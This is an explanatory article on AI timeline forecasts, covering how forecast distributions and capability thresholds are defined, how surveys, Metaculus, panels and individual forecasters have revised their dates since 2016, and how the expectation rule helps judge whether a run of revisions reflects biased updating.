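# Why AI timeline forecasts have mostly moved earlier, and how to plan when the updating may be biased

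## What an AI timeline forecast says

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability. Forecasters choose different levels. Some ask when AI will take over all the programming at an AI company, others ask when it will do every human task, and many use the loose label artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that matches or beats people at most cognitive work. These estimates matter for planning because a law or research programme that needs ten years to produce results is worth much less if the technology arrives in five.

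AI timeline forecasts vary widely. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares two of them. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. The researcher Ege Erdil's middle estimate for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Most forecasts moved earlier between about 2020 and 2024. In 2025 many moved later, and in early 2026 many moved earlier again.

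### Reading a distribution

A careful AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution. It assigns probability to all the years in which the event might happen, and some to the chance that it never does. The single year reported in headlines is one point on that distribution, and it matters a good deal which point it is.

Ord reports a probability distribution from early 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now forecasts with the AI Futures Project. It covers when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The single most likely year (the mode) is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI will exist by then. His median, the date by which he thinks arrival is 50% likely, is 2030. His 10th percentile, the date by which he sees a 10% chance, falls in 2027, and his 90th falls sometime after 2050. Those two dates bound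 his 80% interval, which leaves a 20% chance that the true date falls outside it.

The most likely year comes before the median because the curve is lopsided. Arrival cannot come earlier than today but could be delayed for a very long time, so the curve has a long tail on the late side. Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland gave an even more lopsided forecast for the automation of coding in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). His 10th percentile was mid-2027, his median was mid-2032 and his 90th percentile was 2085. The median is five years after the 10th percentile and more than fifty years before the 90th.

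Ord also divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential term, with a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Someone told only "2030" or "four years" would guess a range of about three to five years and miss most of this spread. A forecast with a late median can also leave room for early arrival. Ord's own median, for a more demanding level of AI, is 2038, but in an August 2026 interview that Robert Wiblin summarised, he still could not rule out arrival within nine months.

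Newspapers have already confused the mode with the median. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development in 2027. That was their most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median was by then 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. When the group released a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers, including *The Guardian*, reported that its forecast had moved much later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the reporters had compared the old most likely year with newer figures of a different kind. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a smaller change than the comparison with 2027 suggests.

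Some of those newer figures were model outputs rather than anyone's forecast. A modeller can get a date by running the model once with every input at its median value, but this date can differ noticeably from the median of thousands of runs with varied inputs. The forecaster may also disagree with the model. Lifland's version of the 2025 model put the automation of coding in late 2030, but he moved his own median to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data that it left out. The AI Futures Project calls the adjusted figure an "all-things-considered" forecast, and this is the figure to use when checking whether a forecaster has changed his mind.

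### Median date and time remaining

A forecast can be stated as a date or as a number of years from now. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), a poll of machine-learning researchers, the pooled answer was 37 years, or 2059. If researchers answered "37 years" again in 2023, the time remaining would be unchanged, but the median date would move to 2060.

A forecaster who says every year that a technology is twenty years away sounds consistent, but her median date moves one year later each year. By contrast, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has put a 50% chance on human-level AI by 2028 ever since 2001, according to the AI Futures Project. His date has stayed the same while the time remaining has shrunk from 27 years to two.

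Charts of AI timeline forecasts often plot the years remaining, which fall as time passes even if the predicted date stays the same. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, shows the average estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus falling from 50 years to five within four years. Four years of that 45-year drop are due to time passing, and the other 41 are due to the predicted date moving earlier. The correction is small here, but it can reverse the direction of a forecast that moves slowly. If the years remaining fall by only two over a four-year period, the predicted date has moved two years later.

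### Which capability, exactly

The AI Futures Project avoids the word AGI where it can and uses a series of narrower thresholds instead. The table lists four of them, along with the term AI Impacts uses in its surveys, in rough order of difficulty.

| Threshold | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
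| Superhuman AI researcher | AI matches the best human researcher at choosing and interpreting experiments, and can do all AI research without people |
| Top-expert AI (the level in Kokotajlo's distribution above) | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers |
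| Superintelligence | At virtually all cognitive tasks, AI leads the best humans by far more than they lead the median professional |

It is debatable whether high-level machine intelligence or superintelligence would come first. The definition of high-level machine intelligence includes physical work and the definition of superintelligence doesn't, so superintelligence could in principle exist before any robot can fit pipes as cheaply as a plumber.

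Transformative AI does not fit on the ladder because it is defined by its effects. Ord uses the term for AI capable enough to change civilisation. The signs he gives are that it could take over from humanity if its aims were wrong, that it has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that it has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He admits that the boundary is vague, but defends it as practical because most plans need to have produced results before AI reaches that point.

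There is no agreed way to convert a forecast date for one threshold into a date for another. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for top-expert AI was about one year after his median for the automated coder. Lifland, working on the same team with the same model, had a gap of about three years. So when one person says 2029 for coding and another says 2035 for top-expert AI, part of the six-year difference may be disagreement about how fast AI is advancing, and part is the distance between the two thresholds. An outsider cannot work out how much comes from each.

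Small differences in wording can distort forecasts even more. The 2023 AI Impacts survey asked some researchers when machines will be able to do every task, and others when machines will be able to carry out every occupation, which the survey calls full automation of labour. The median answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. 80,000 Hours finds this hard to explain, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and suggests that respondents may have pictured a few jobs, such as the priesthood, that people would keep for themselves. Perhaps they did, though the survey's wording for the first question already told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage and to think of "feasibility, not adoption". Because two nearly equivalent questions produced medians 69 years apart, neither figure should be treated as accurate to the year.

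Metaculus defines AGI by four conditions, one of which involves robotics. 80,000 Hours objects that this definition is too strict, because robots lag behind software, and also too lenient, because a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs. A February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued that the best existing systems already count as AGI, which would leave no arrival date to forecast.

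Besides the threshold, a forecast may carry a condition. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its dates from then on would assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. The group acknowledged that it had not been clear about this before and that some of its members had already been assuming this. A reader who expects regulation to slow development should therefore choose a later date than the group's, even if she agrees with it about the technology.

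### Where the forecasts come from

Nearly all AI timeline forecasts come from four kinds of source. Surveys of researchers collect answers to fixed questions from people who publish in the field. The 2023 AI Impacts survey, with 2,778 participants, is probably the largest. Forecasting platforms, the best known of which is Metaculus, pool hundreds of users' estimates on a standing question. Forecasting panels, such as the 33 "superforecasters" questioned in 2022 or the team called Samotsvety, consist of people chosen for their good record on nearer events. Finally, some individuals and small groups use explicit models, in which they estimate each quantity they think drives progress and calculate a date from the results. The researcher Ajeya Cotra did this in 2020, when she asked how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain.

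80,000 Hours counts the leaders of AI companies as another group. They know the most about unreleased systems, but they have a financial interest in sounding hopeful. The other groups have weaknesses too. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field. Metaculus seems to attract people who are unusually interested in AI, and the superforecasters of 2022 knew fairly little about it.

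A survey median also needs some care because it combines many people's forecasts. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analyst fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs and then combines the curves, and both steps require judgement (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Respondents asked for the year in which the chance reaches 50% give substantially different answers from those asked for the chance by a given year. Individual researchers' forecasts, which the pooled curve combines, range from a few years to centuries.

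Timeline forecasts can differ by decades depending on their source. When Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the leading forecasts in 2023, its staff weighted them by how much they trusted each one. The weighted median arrival year was 2089 for the explicit models and 2045 for the personal and group judgements. Much of the difference arises because several of the models relied only on broad historical patterns and assigned a lot of probability to arrival centuries away.

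### Revisions and biased updating

A revision is the change between two forecasts of the same event by the same person or group. In April 2026, for example, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his median for top-expert AI by about as much, so the distribution described above is slightly out of date. A revision can also change the probability of an event by a fixed date. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%.

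A forecast date can change because the event or the group of forecasters is different. Cotra's median for transformative AI went from about 2050 in her 2020 report to 2040 two years later, but Epoch AI notes that one of her reasons was a lower bar for what counts as transformative, so part of the shift came from forecasting an easier event. The AI Impacts survey went from about 700 respondents at two venues in 2022 to 2,778 at six in 2023, so some of the change between those years could come from asking different people.

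Updating is biased when a forecaster could predict the average of her future revisions but doesn't make that change now. Suppose a forecaster's median is 2040, but she thinks it will probably be 2037 next year, only because it has always moved earlier. She already has a reason to choose an earlier date and isn't using it. A long run of revisions in one direction is a reason to suspect this bias, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. A forecaster who makes good use of what she knows can still meet several surprises in a row that point the same way, and many forecasters who watched the same few AI systems will have been surprised together.

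The distinction matters to planners because anyone who accepts today's median will start preparing too late if forecasters have been slow to take in the evidence. If forecasters have simply been surprised, a planner who moves the date earlier is acting on evidence that does not yet exist, and will give up slower projects that there would have been time to finish. Planners therefore need to know whether the movement of the forecasts is evidence of bias, and what to do if it may be.

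## How forecasts have moved since 2016

In AI Impacts' surveys of machine-learning researchers, the median date for high-level machine intelligence hardly changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier by 2023. Metaculus users and some individual forecasters had begun moving their forecasts earlier around 2020.

The table below gives median dates from people and groups who have answered the same question, or nearly the same one, more than once. The dates from surveys up to 2023 come from Grace, Stewart and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Those from December 2024 come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

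| Forecaster | Event | Earlier median | Later median | Movement of the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys | High-level machine intelligence | 2061 (2016) | 2060 (2022) | 1 year earlier |
| AI Impacts surveys | High-level machine intelligence | 2060 (2022) | 2047 (2023) | 13 years earlier |
| AI Impacts surveys | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 (2023) | 2042 (December 2024) | 5 years earlier |
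| AI Impacts surveys | Full automation of labour | 2164 (2022) | 2116 (2023) | 48 years earlier |
| AI Impacts surveys | Full automation of labour | 2116 (2023) | 2098 (December 2024) | 18 years earlier |
| Metaculus | AGI | About 2070 (2020) | 2031 (December 2024) | About 39 years earlier |
| Metaculus | AGI | 2031 (December 2024) | October 2032 (July 2026) | 1 to 2 years later |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | April 2027 (2025) | August 2028 (July 2026) | 16 months later |
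| Cotra | Transformative AI | About 2050 (2020) | 2040 (2022) | About 10 years earlier |
| Kokotajlo | Top-expert AI | 2028 (April 2025) | End of 2030 (end of 2025) | 2 to 3 years later |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 (start of 2026) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) | Over a year earlier |
| Lifland | Automation of coding (two slightly different definitions) | 2030 (April 2025) | Mid-2032 (end of 2025) | About 2 years later |

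In the table, forecasts move later only after the end of 2024. Some forecasts also moved later before then, but by smaller amounts that the headline medians don't show.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts and its collaborators ran the first survey in 2016. They contacted 1,634 people who had published at NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In 2022 AI Impacts put almost identical questions to recent authors at the same conferences, and the median forecast moved from 2061 to 2060. AI Impacts first published the 2022 figure as 2059, then changed it after small corrections to its code and data, so the shift over six years was no larger than the effect of those corrections. OpenAI released the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 during this period, but whatever researchers learned from them barely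 moved the median.

A different team ran a survey in late 2019 that included some of the 2016 respondents, so it shows whether the same people changed their minds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a median of 2060 among researchers contacted for the first time, compared with 2058 for the 2016 survey. (Grace and colleagues put the 2016 figure at 2061, presumably because they processed the same answers differently.) The people who answered both times moved from 2062 to 2076. There were so few of them that the change was not statistically significant, as the paper reports, and they may not have moved at all. Still, the survey shows no sign that individual researchers were steadily moving their dates earlier before 2022, although their forecasts for several nearer milestones did move earlier.

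The large jump came in the autumn of 2023, after a year in which OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4. About two-thirds of the movement since 2016 came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The early end of the distribution moved much less than the middle. The date by which researchers saw a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved only from 2029 to 2027. For the full automation of labour, the 10% date was later in 2023 than in 2016, although the median was earlier.

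Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier and their forecast for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, but the time remaining fell by a little over a third in both cases. It went from 38 years to 24 for high-level machine intelligence, and from 142 years to 93 for the full automation of labour. Forecasts of more distant dates can shift by more years, so a revision measured in years can exaggerate how much people have changed their minds.

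Forecasts of nearer events moved less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 specific tasks in both 2022 and 2023, and the median date moved one year earlier on average. Researchers expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so many of the dates could not have moved 13 years earlier. But even in the year of the biggest jump, the dates for 21 tasks moved earlier and those for 11 moved later, which suggests that researchers were not simply moving all their forecasts earlier.

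AI Impacts collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. The median for high-level machine intelligence had moved another five years earlier, to 2042, and the median for the full automation of labour had moved to 2098. The team wrote to 19,874 addresses and kept 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its names. If their staff expect earlier dates than academics do, as the heads of these companies seem to, their under-representation would make the survey's median too late. AI Impacts also collected the answers before the reversals of 2025 and 2026, so this series doesn't show whether ordinary researchers changed their forecasts in the same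 way.

### Changed respondents and changed wording

The AI Impacts surveys do not follow a fixed group of people, and the 2023 survey drew respondents from four more publication venues than the previous one. Grace and colleagues report that adding these venues had no notable effect on opinion.

A rough calculation supports them. The largest difference they report between groups of respondents is that people who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than everyone else. Even if nobody in the 2022 sample had studied in Asia and everybody in the 2023 sample had, that would account for only about 11 of the 13 years. The real change in the mix must have been far smaller, so most of the jump has to come from researchers giving earlier answers than similar researchers gave a year before.

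Non-response is harder to rule out. The share of people who replied fell from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, so the people who replied could differ more from those who didn't. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead researcher, Katja Grace, points out that about 10% is normal for a mailing list of this size. She also looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not replied in 2023, and found that people who had studied in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average person. Because that group expects earlier dates, a representative sample would have given a median somewhat before 2047.

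The wording of the question has a much larger effect than the choice of respondents. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents in what year high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and asked others how likely it was by a given year. The median forecast was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second. Nobody knows which version produces better forecasts, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

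This does not explain the jump between 2022 and 2023, because AI Impacts used both versions in both surveys and combined them the same way. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined answer of 37 years AI Impacts first published for 2022. Wording is a much more serious problem when comparing surveys by different teams. AI Impacts warns that the 2019 survey team reworded many of the questions, and that team's definition covered machines able to do "every or almost every task". The 2019 survey's forecast of 2060 is therefore weak evidence that opinion did not change between 2016 and 2019.

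Every survey has found a gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations. In 2016, 2022 and 2023 the median for automating all occupations was more than sixty years after the median for automating all tasks, and in December 2024 it was 56 years after. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but they point to some differences between the questions. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first thought about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, which may have made full automation seem harder. They may also have pictured more physical work, or imagined employers actually replacing people, though they were told not to.

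The same respondents named an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics (91 mentions), the sciences (77) and healthcare (56). If respondents had been thinking of jobs like the priesthood, as 80,000 Hours suggested, religious or caring work should have come near the top. Instead, many AI researchers seem to have expected work like their own to outlast almost all other work.

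The choice between the two questions can change the headline forecast by decades. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* summarises a reanalysis that pools the answers about tasks and occupations. In the pooled results, the median expert gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. These dates differ from the published 2047 only because the analyst combined the answers differently, though a reader comparing them could easily conclude that experts had become more sceptical. Forecasts for both original questions moved earlier from 2022 to 2023 and again to December 2024, so the direction of movement does not depend on which question is used.

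### Metaculus

Metaculus normally keeps a question's wording the same while it is open, which removes one of the difficulties with surveys. In 2020 its users put AGI about fifty years away. By December 2024 they gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 25% chance by 2027.

Since then the forecast date has moved later. On 26 July 2026, the latest reading available, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed a median of October 2032. That was a little over six years away, compared with between six and seven years in December 2024, so the time remaining hardly changed in more than a year and a half. The forecast for a separate question with a lower bar, on "weakly general AI", also moved later, from April 2027 in 2025 to August 2028 in July 2026.

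Anyone can join a Metaculus question, so the forecast can move without anyone changing their mind. The AGI question had more than 1,000 responses at the end of 2024, and about 1,900 people had forecast on it by July 2026. If the newcomers were more sceptical than existing forecasters, they could have caused the whole slip to a date one or two years later. But newcomers are very unlikely to have caused the fall from 2070 to 2031. Early forecasters would have had to keep dates around 2070 while being far outnumbered by newcomers with much earlier dates, and that wouldn't explain why researchers and individual forecasters also moved earlier in those years.

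### Individual forecasters

Following one person is the surest way to avoid the problem of changing crowds. Ajeya Cotra is a good case because she explained her revision in detail when she published it in 2022. She raised her probability that transformative AI would arrive by 2036 from 15% in 2020 to 35% in 2022. Her whole distribution also moved earlier and became narrower. The year by which she gave it a 10% chance of arriving moved from about 2032 to about 2026, and the year for a 60% chance moved from about 2064 to about 2050.

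She expressed the size of the change as a ratio of odds. A 15% chance means odds of 0.15 to 0.85, or about 0.18, and a 35% chance means 0.35 to 0.65, or about 0.54, which is about three times as high. For her revision to be right, everything she had seen and worked out since 2020 would have to be about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

Little of that came from watching AI systems improve. She ranked her lower bar for transformative AI as the most important reason. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, particularly scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most machine-learning research would be enough.

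If Cotra is right about how much automated research would speed things up, the harder event she had in mind in 2020 also comes earlier. Suppose people would need ten more years to build an AI scientist without AI help. If AI systems made them ten times faster, they would need one year.

Her next reason was that, on reflection, she no longer believed the first transformative systems would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, so she expected them to be cheaper to build. New evidence mattered less. AI systems had continued to improve as companies made them larger, but she had already given an 80% chance that enough scaling would work, so this raised her confidence only modestly. Some test results had beaten forecasters' expectations, but she was unsure how much weight to give them. She also corrected an error in her model's figure for the cost of computing.

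Cotra warned that the numbers were rough, and that she would have given meaningfully different answers on another day in 2020 or if the question had been put differently. Her ten-year revision therefore probably contains some noise, although her reasons make its direction clear enough.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have since moved their forecasts both later and earlier. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for top-expert AI earlier, to around the middle of 2029. This undid more than half of the previous year's delay, but his median was still later than it had been in April 2025.

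Lifland moved his forecast later in 2025, by more than the dates suggest. His old median, 2030, was for a superhuman coder, and his new one was for an automated coder, which is slightly easier to reach. If he had still expected the same progress, the new date should have been earlier than the old one. In 2026 he moved his forecast earlier.

One reason for the later dates is that the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research when the scenario begins. A lower starting point pushes the forecast later even if everything since then has gone as expected. Actual progress has also been slower. When the group graded its predictions in August 2026, it found that AI was advancing at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

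In the August 2026 update, a forecasting group changed its forecast very little despite changing its method a great deal. Until then the group had relied on the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need for them. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, so the group added two other ways of estimating the date. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the group prefers, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

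A simplified version of the uplift method uses three numbers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI already makes coding twice as fast, so the uplift is 2 and the gain over unaided work is 1. He thinks an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20, or a gain of 19. If the gain doubles every five months, going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The automated coder would then arrive 21 months after August 2026, in about May 2028.

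The result depends heavily on the inputs. The group calculated a doubling time of about 3.5 months from surveys of Anthropic's employees, and using that figure would bring the date forward to about November 2027. Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower. A METR study found an uplift of as little as 1.04, though METR thinks its method made the figure too low. If the forecast started from 1.04 and kept the five-month doubling time, the automated coder would not arrive until spring 2030.

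Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from the time-horizon, revenue and uplift methods, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the inputs for each method without knowing his earlier forecast. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but admits that it may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". Such a bias would keep a forecast too close to its old value, whether the evidence supported an earlier or a later date.

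The dates the group forecast in August were slightly earlier than those it forecast in April, but part of the change may come from its new rule of assuming that no government slows AI down.

To see whether other forecasters had also reversed direction, the forecasting company FutureSearch compared the forecasts of people who had published at least two with dates and some indication of their uncertainty. In 2023 and 2024, most of them moved their forecasts earlier, though some, including the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, did not. In 2025, most who changed their forecasts moved them later. These included Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford, as well as Kokotajlo, Lifland and the Metaculus community. Only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier.

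The comparison is useful for showing which direction forecasts moved, but not for much more. FutureSearch grouped the forecasts into four periods, so a forecast from August 2025 counts as late 2025. It had to guess many of the uncertainty ranges. It also treated quite different thresholds as equivalent, including the superhuman coder and the automation of 99% of remote work. Some people also changed their own definition between forecasts.

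The unanimity of early 2026 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers only people who revised their forecasts and leaves out anyone who saw the same evidence and didn't move. Many of these forecasters also read one another's work, so their conclusions were not independent. The FutureSearch comparison does show that the AI Futures Project was not alone in lengthening its timelines in 2025, or in changing direction again afterward.

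### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is better designed for measuring revisions because it can ask the same people a question more than once. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel, a standing group of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its eighth round ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

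The article gives no earlier LEAP forecast of the same event, so these dates do not show an update, despite the title. The panel had previously answered a different question, about the impact of AI by 2040. That question uses a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a "technology of the decade" (such as credit cards), level 8 a technology of the century (such as electricity), and level 9 a technology of the millennium (such as agriculture).

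The same 264 experts and superforecasters answered this question in the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and new panel members cannot explain the rise. However, about 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

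A higher expected impact by 2040 is consistent with an earlier date for AGI but doesn't require one. A forecaster could keep the same date and decide that AI will change more before then, or that businesses will adopt it faster. The panel's only earlier forecast is from the summer of 2025, so we can't tell whether its estimate rose steadily or fell and then recovered, as several individual forecasters' estimates did.

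LEAP's AGI date is the panel's forecast of when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. To count as AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much as a person.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of that. The overall probability therefore reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The median expert put the conditional probability at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so the overall median falls in about 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions, but 2057 is a better date than 2050 for comparing LEAP with a survey that has no such condition.

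Comparing the 2022 forecasting tournament with LEAP gives poor evidence that anyone changed their mind, because the two used different definitions and different people, and the tournament's expert group was small enough for a few unusual members to shift the median. In the tournament, about 33 superforecasters gave a median of 2060 for "advanced AI" and about two dozen experts gave 2046. LEAP's published dates are 13 years earlier for superforecasters and four years later for experts.

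## When a sound forecast can be expected to move one way

To judge whether a run of earlier dates is a sign of bias, we need to know how sound forecasts change over time. If a forecaster makes full use of what she knows, probability theory limits how her forecasts can change. This condition is looser than many people suppose, and it applies to only some of the numbers that AI forecasters publish.

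### The expectation rule

Let A be the event that AGI arrives by 2040, and let N be some news that may come out next year, such as an AI system passing a difficult test. The law of total probability splits the chance of A into two cases, one where the news comes and one where it doesn't:

P(A) = P(N) × P(A | N) + P(not N) × P(A | not N)

The vertical bar means "given that". The left side is the forecaster's probability today. The right side is the average of the two probabilities she might hold next year, weighted by how likely she is to end up with each. More possible outcomes add more terms, but the equation still holds. Writing p(t) for her probability at time t, and E for an average over everything that might happen next, this becomes:

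E[ p(t+1) | what she knows at time t ] = p(t)

Under the expectation rule, a forecaster's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale.

Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI system has a 30% chance of passing a test. If it passes, she will put the probability of AGI by 2040 at 70%, and if it fails, she will put it at 40%. Her probability today should be 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 40%, or 49%. If she gives 40% today because no system has passed yet, she is ignoring the 30% chance that this one will.

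*Beliefs Across Time*, a forecasting lecture by Denain and Steinhardt, shows how to detect a breach of the rule before the outcome is known. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain on Friday at 80% every Monday and 20% every Tuesday must be wrong on at least one of those days, because it can't rain on both 80% and 20% of Fridays. A forecaster who gives 50% every Monday, then moves to 60% in half the weeks and 40% in the other half, could be right on both days. The lecture notes that a breach shows something is wrong with the forecasts but not how to correct them.

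Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrates the rule with witch trials in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, they said the devil had held her back. Two opposite outcomes cannot both raise the probability of guilt. Similarly, a forecaster who would move her AGI date earlier whether the next model was impressive or disappointing should have moved it already.

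### Likely direction and average change

Under the rule, the average expected revision is zero, but one direction can still be more likely than the other. In an essay on how people change their minds about AI risk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines someone who is 99% sure that Donald Trump has won an election and is about to read the result in the newspaper. She has a 99% chance of becoming more confident by one percentage point and a 1% chance of becoming less confident by 99 points. The average change is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99, which is zero. She therefore has no reason to change her forecast before she opens the paper, even though she is almost certain that her confidence will rise.

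Gregory Lewis argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that lopsided possibilities like these are common, so sound forecasts will often move steadily in one direction. He was partly answering Yudkowsky, who had complained of "watching others slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" and wondered whether Metaculus would do better to predict what its own forecast would be in three years.

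One of Lewis's examples is the 2022 French presidential election. That January, Metaculus users gave Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election. Someone who agreed with them should have expected the next piece of news to favour Macron, because news tends to favour candidates who are going to win. Lewis supposes that good news would raise the forecast to 63% and bad news would lower it to 54%. For these to average 60%, good news must have a two in three chance. If good news arrives, the forecaster becomes more confident that Macron will win, so she expects more of it. Her forecast could rise for months without her having made a mistake.

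Lewis concludes that a forecaster should usually expect her probability to rise if it is above 50% and to fall if it is below 50%.

Carlsmith mostly agrees, but he gives an exception that he credits to Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will tell you so. A waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. There is an 80% chance that you will find no sign, which would raise your risk to 10%. You should therefore expect to become more worried about something you think probably won't happen. The example only works if you can't hear how big the waterfall is before you pass the sign.

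An AI forecast can have the same structure. Someone may think AGI by 2035 is unlikely, but expect the next few generations of AI systems to improve enough to keep it possible. Her estimate will then probably rise for a while before it falls. The rule still limits how far it can rise. In the boat example, a risk of 8% with an 80% chance of rising could rise to at most 10%, because 80% of 10% already accounts for the whole 8%.

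### Means and medians

AI forecasts are usually given as dates, and a mean date behaves differently from a median date. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AGI is 10 years away and a 40% chance that it is 60 years away. Her mean is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 60 = 30 years. If decisive evidence arrives tomorrow, the mean has a 60% chance of falling by 20 years and a 40% chance of rising by 30. It is more likely to move earlier than later, but its expected change is 0.6 × (−20) + 0.4 × 30 = 0, so she has no reason to move it in advance.

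Evidence usually comes in smaller pieces, which can produce a long run of revisions. Suppose AI systems take a series of tests over a few months. Each test has an 80% chance of a good result if AGI is 10 years away and a 40% chance if it is 60 years away. The table shows how the forecast changes if every result is good, ignoring the few months that pass.

| Good results in a row | Chance that AGI is 10 years away | Mean wait | Chance of a run at least this long |
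|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30 years | |
| 1 | 75% | 22.5 years | 64% |
| 2 | 86% | 17.1 years | 45% |
| 3 | 92% | 13.8 years | 33% |
| 4 | 96% | 12.0 years | 26% |
| 5 | 98% | 11.0 years | 20% |

This forecaster uses every result correctly, yet she has a one in five chance of moving her mean earlier five times in a row, compared with a chance of about 3% for five heads in a row from a fair coin. After four good results, she has a 78% chance of a fifth. A fifth good result would move her mean only one year earlier, while a bad result would move it about three and a half years later, so the average change is still zero.

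Forecasts with a long tail of late dates behave similarly. Lewis points out that most evidence will pull the mean towards the most likely dates, and occasionally some will move it much later.

The expectation rule does not apply to the median. In the first example, the median is 10 years because more than half the probability is on the early date. After decisive evidence, it has a 60% chance of staying at 10 and a 40% chance of moving to 60, so its expected value is 30. The forecaster can therefore expect her median to move 20 years later on average, but she would still be wrong to change it now.

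If we swap the weights, so that she gives a 40% chance to 10 years and 60% to 60 years, her median starts at 60 years. One good test result raises the chance of 10 years from 40% to 57%, and the median drops to 10 years. Modest evidence can therefore change a median by decades.

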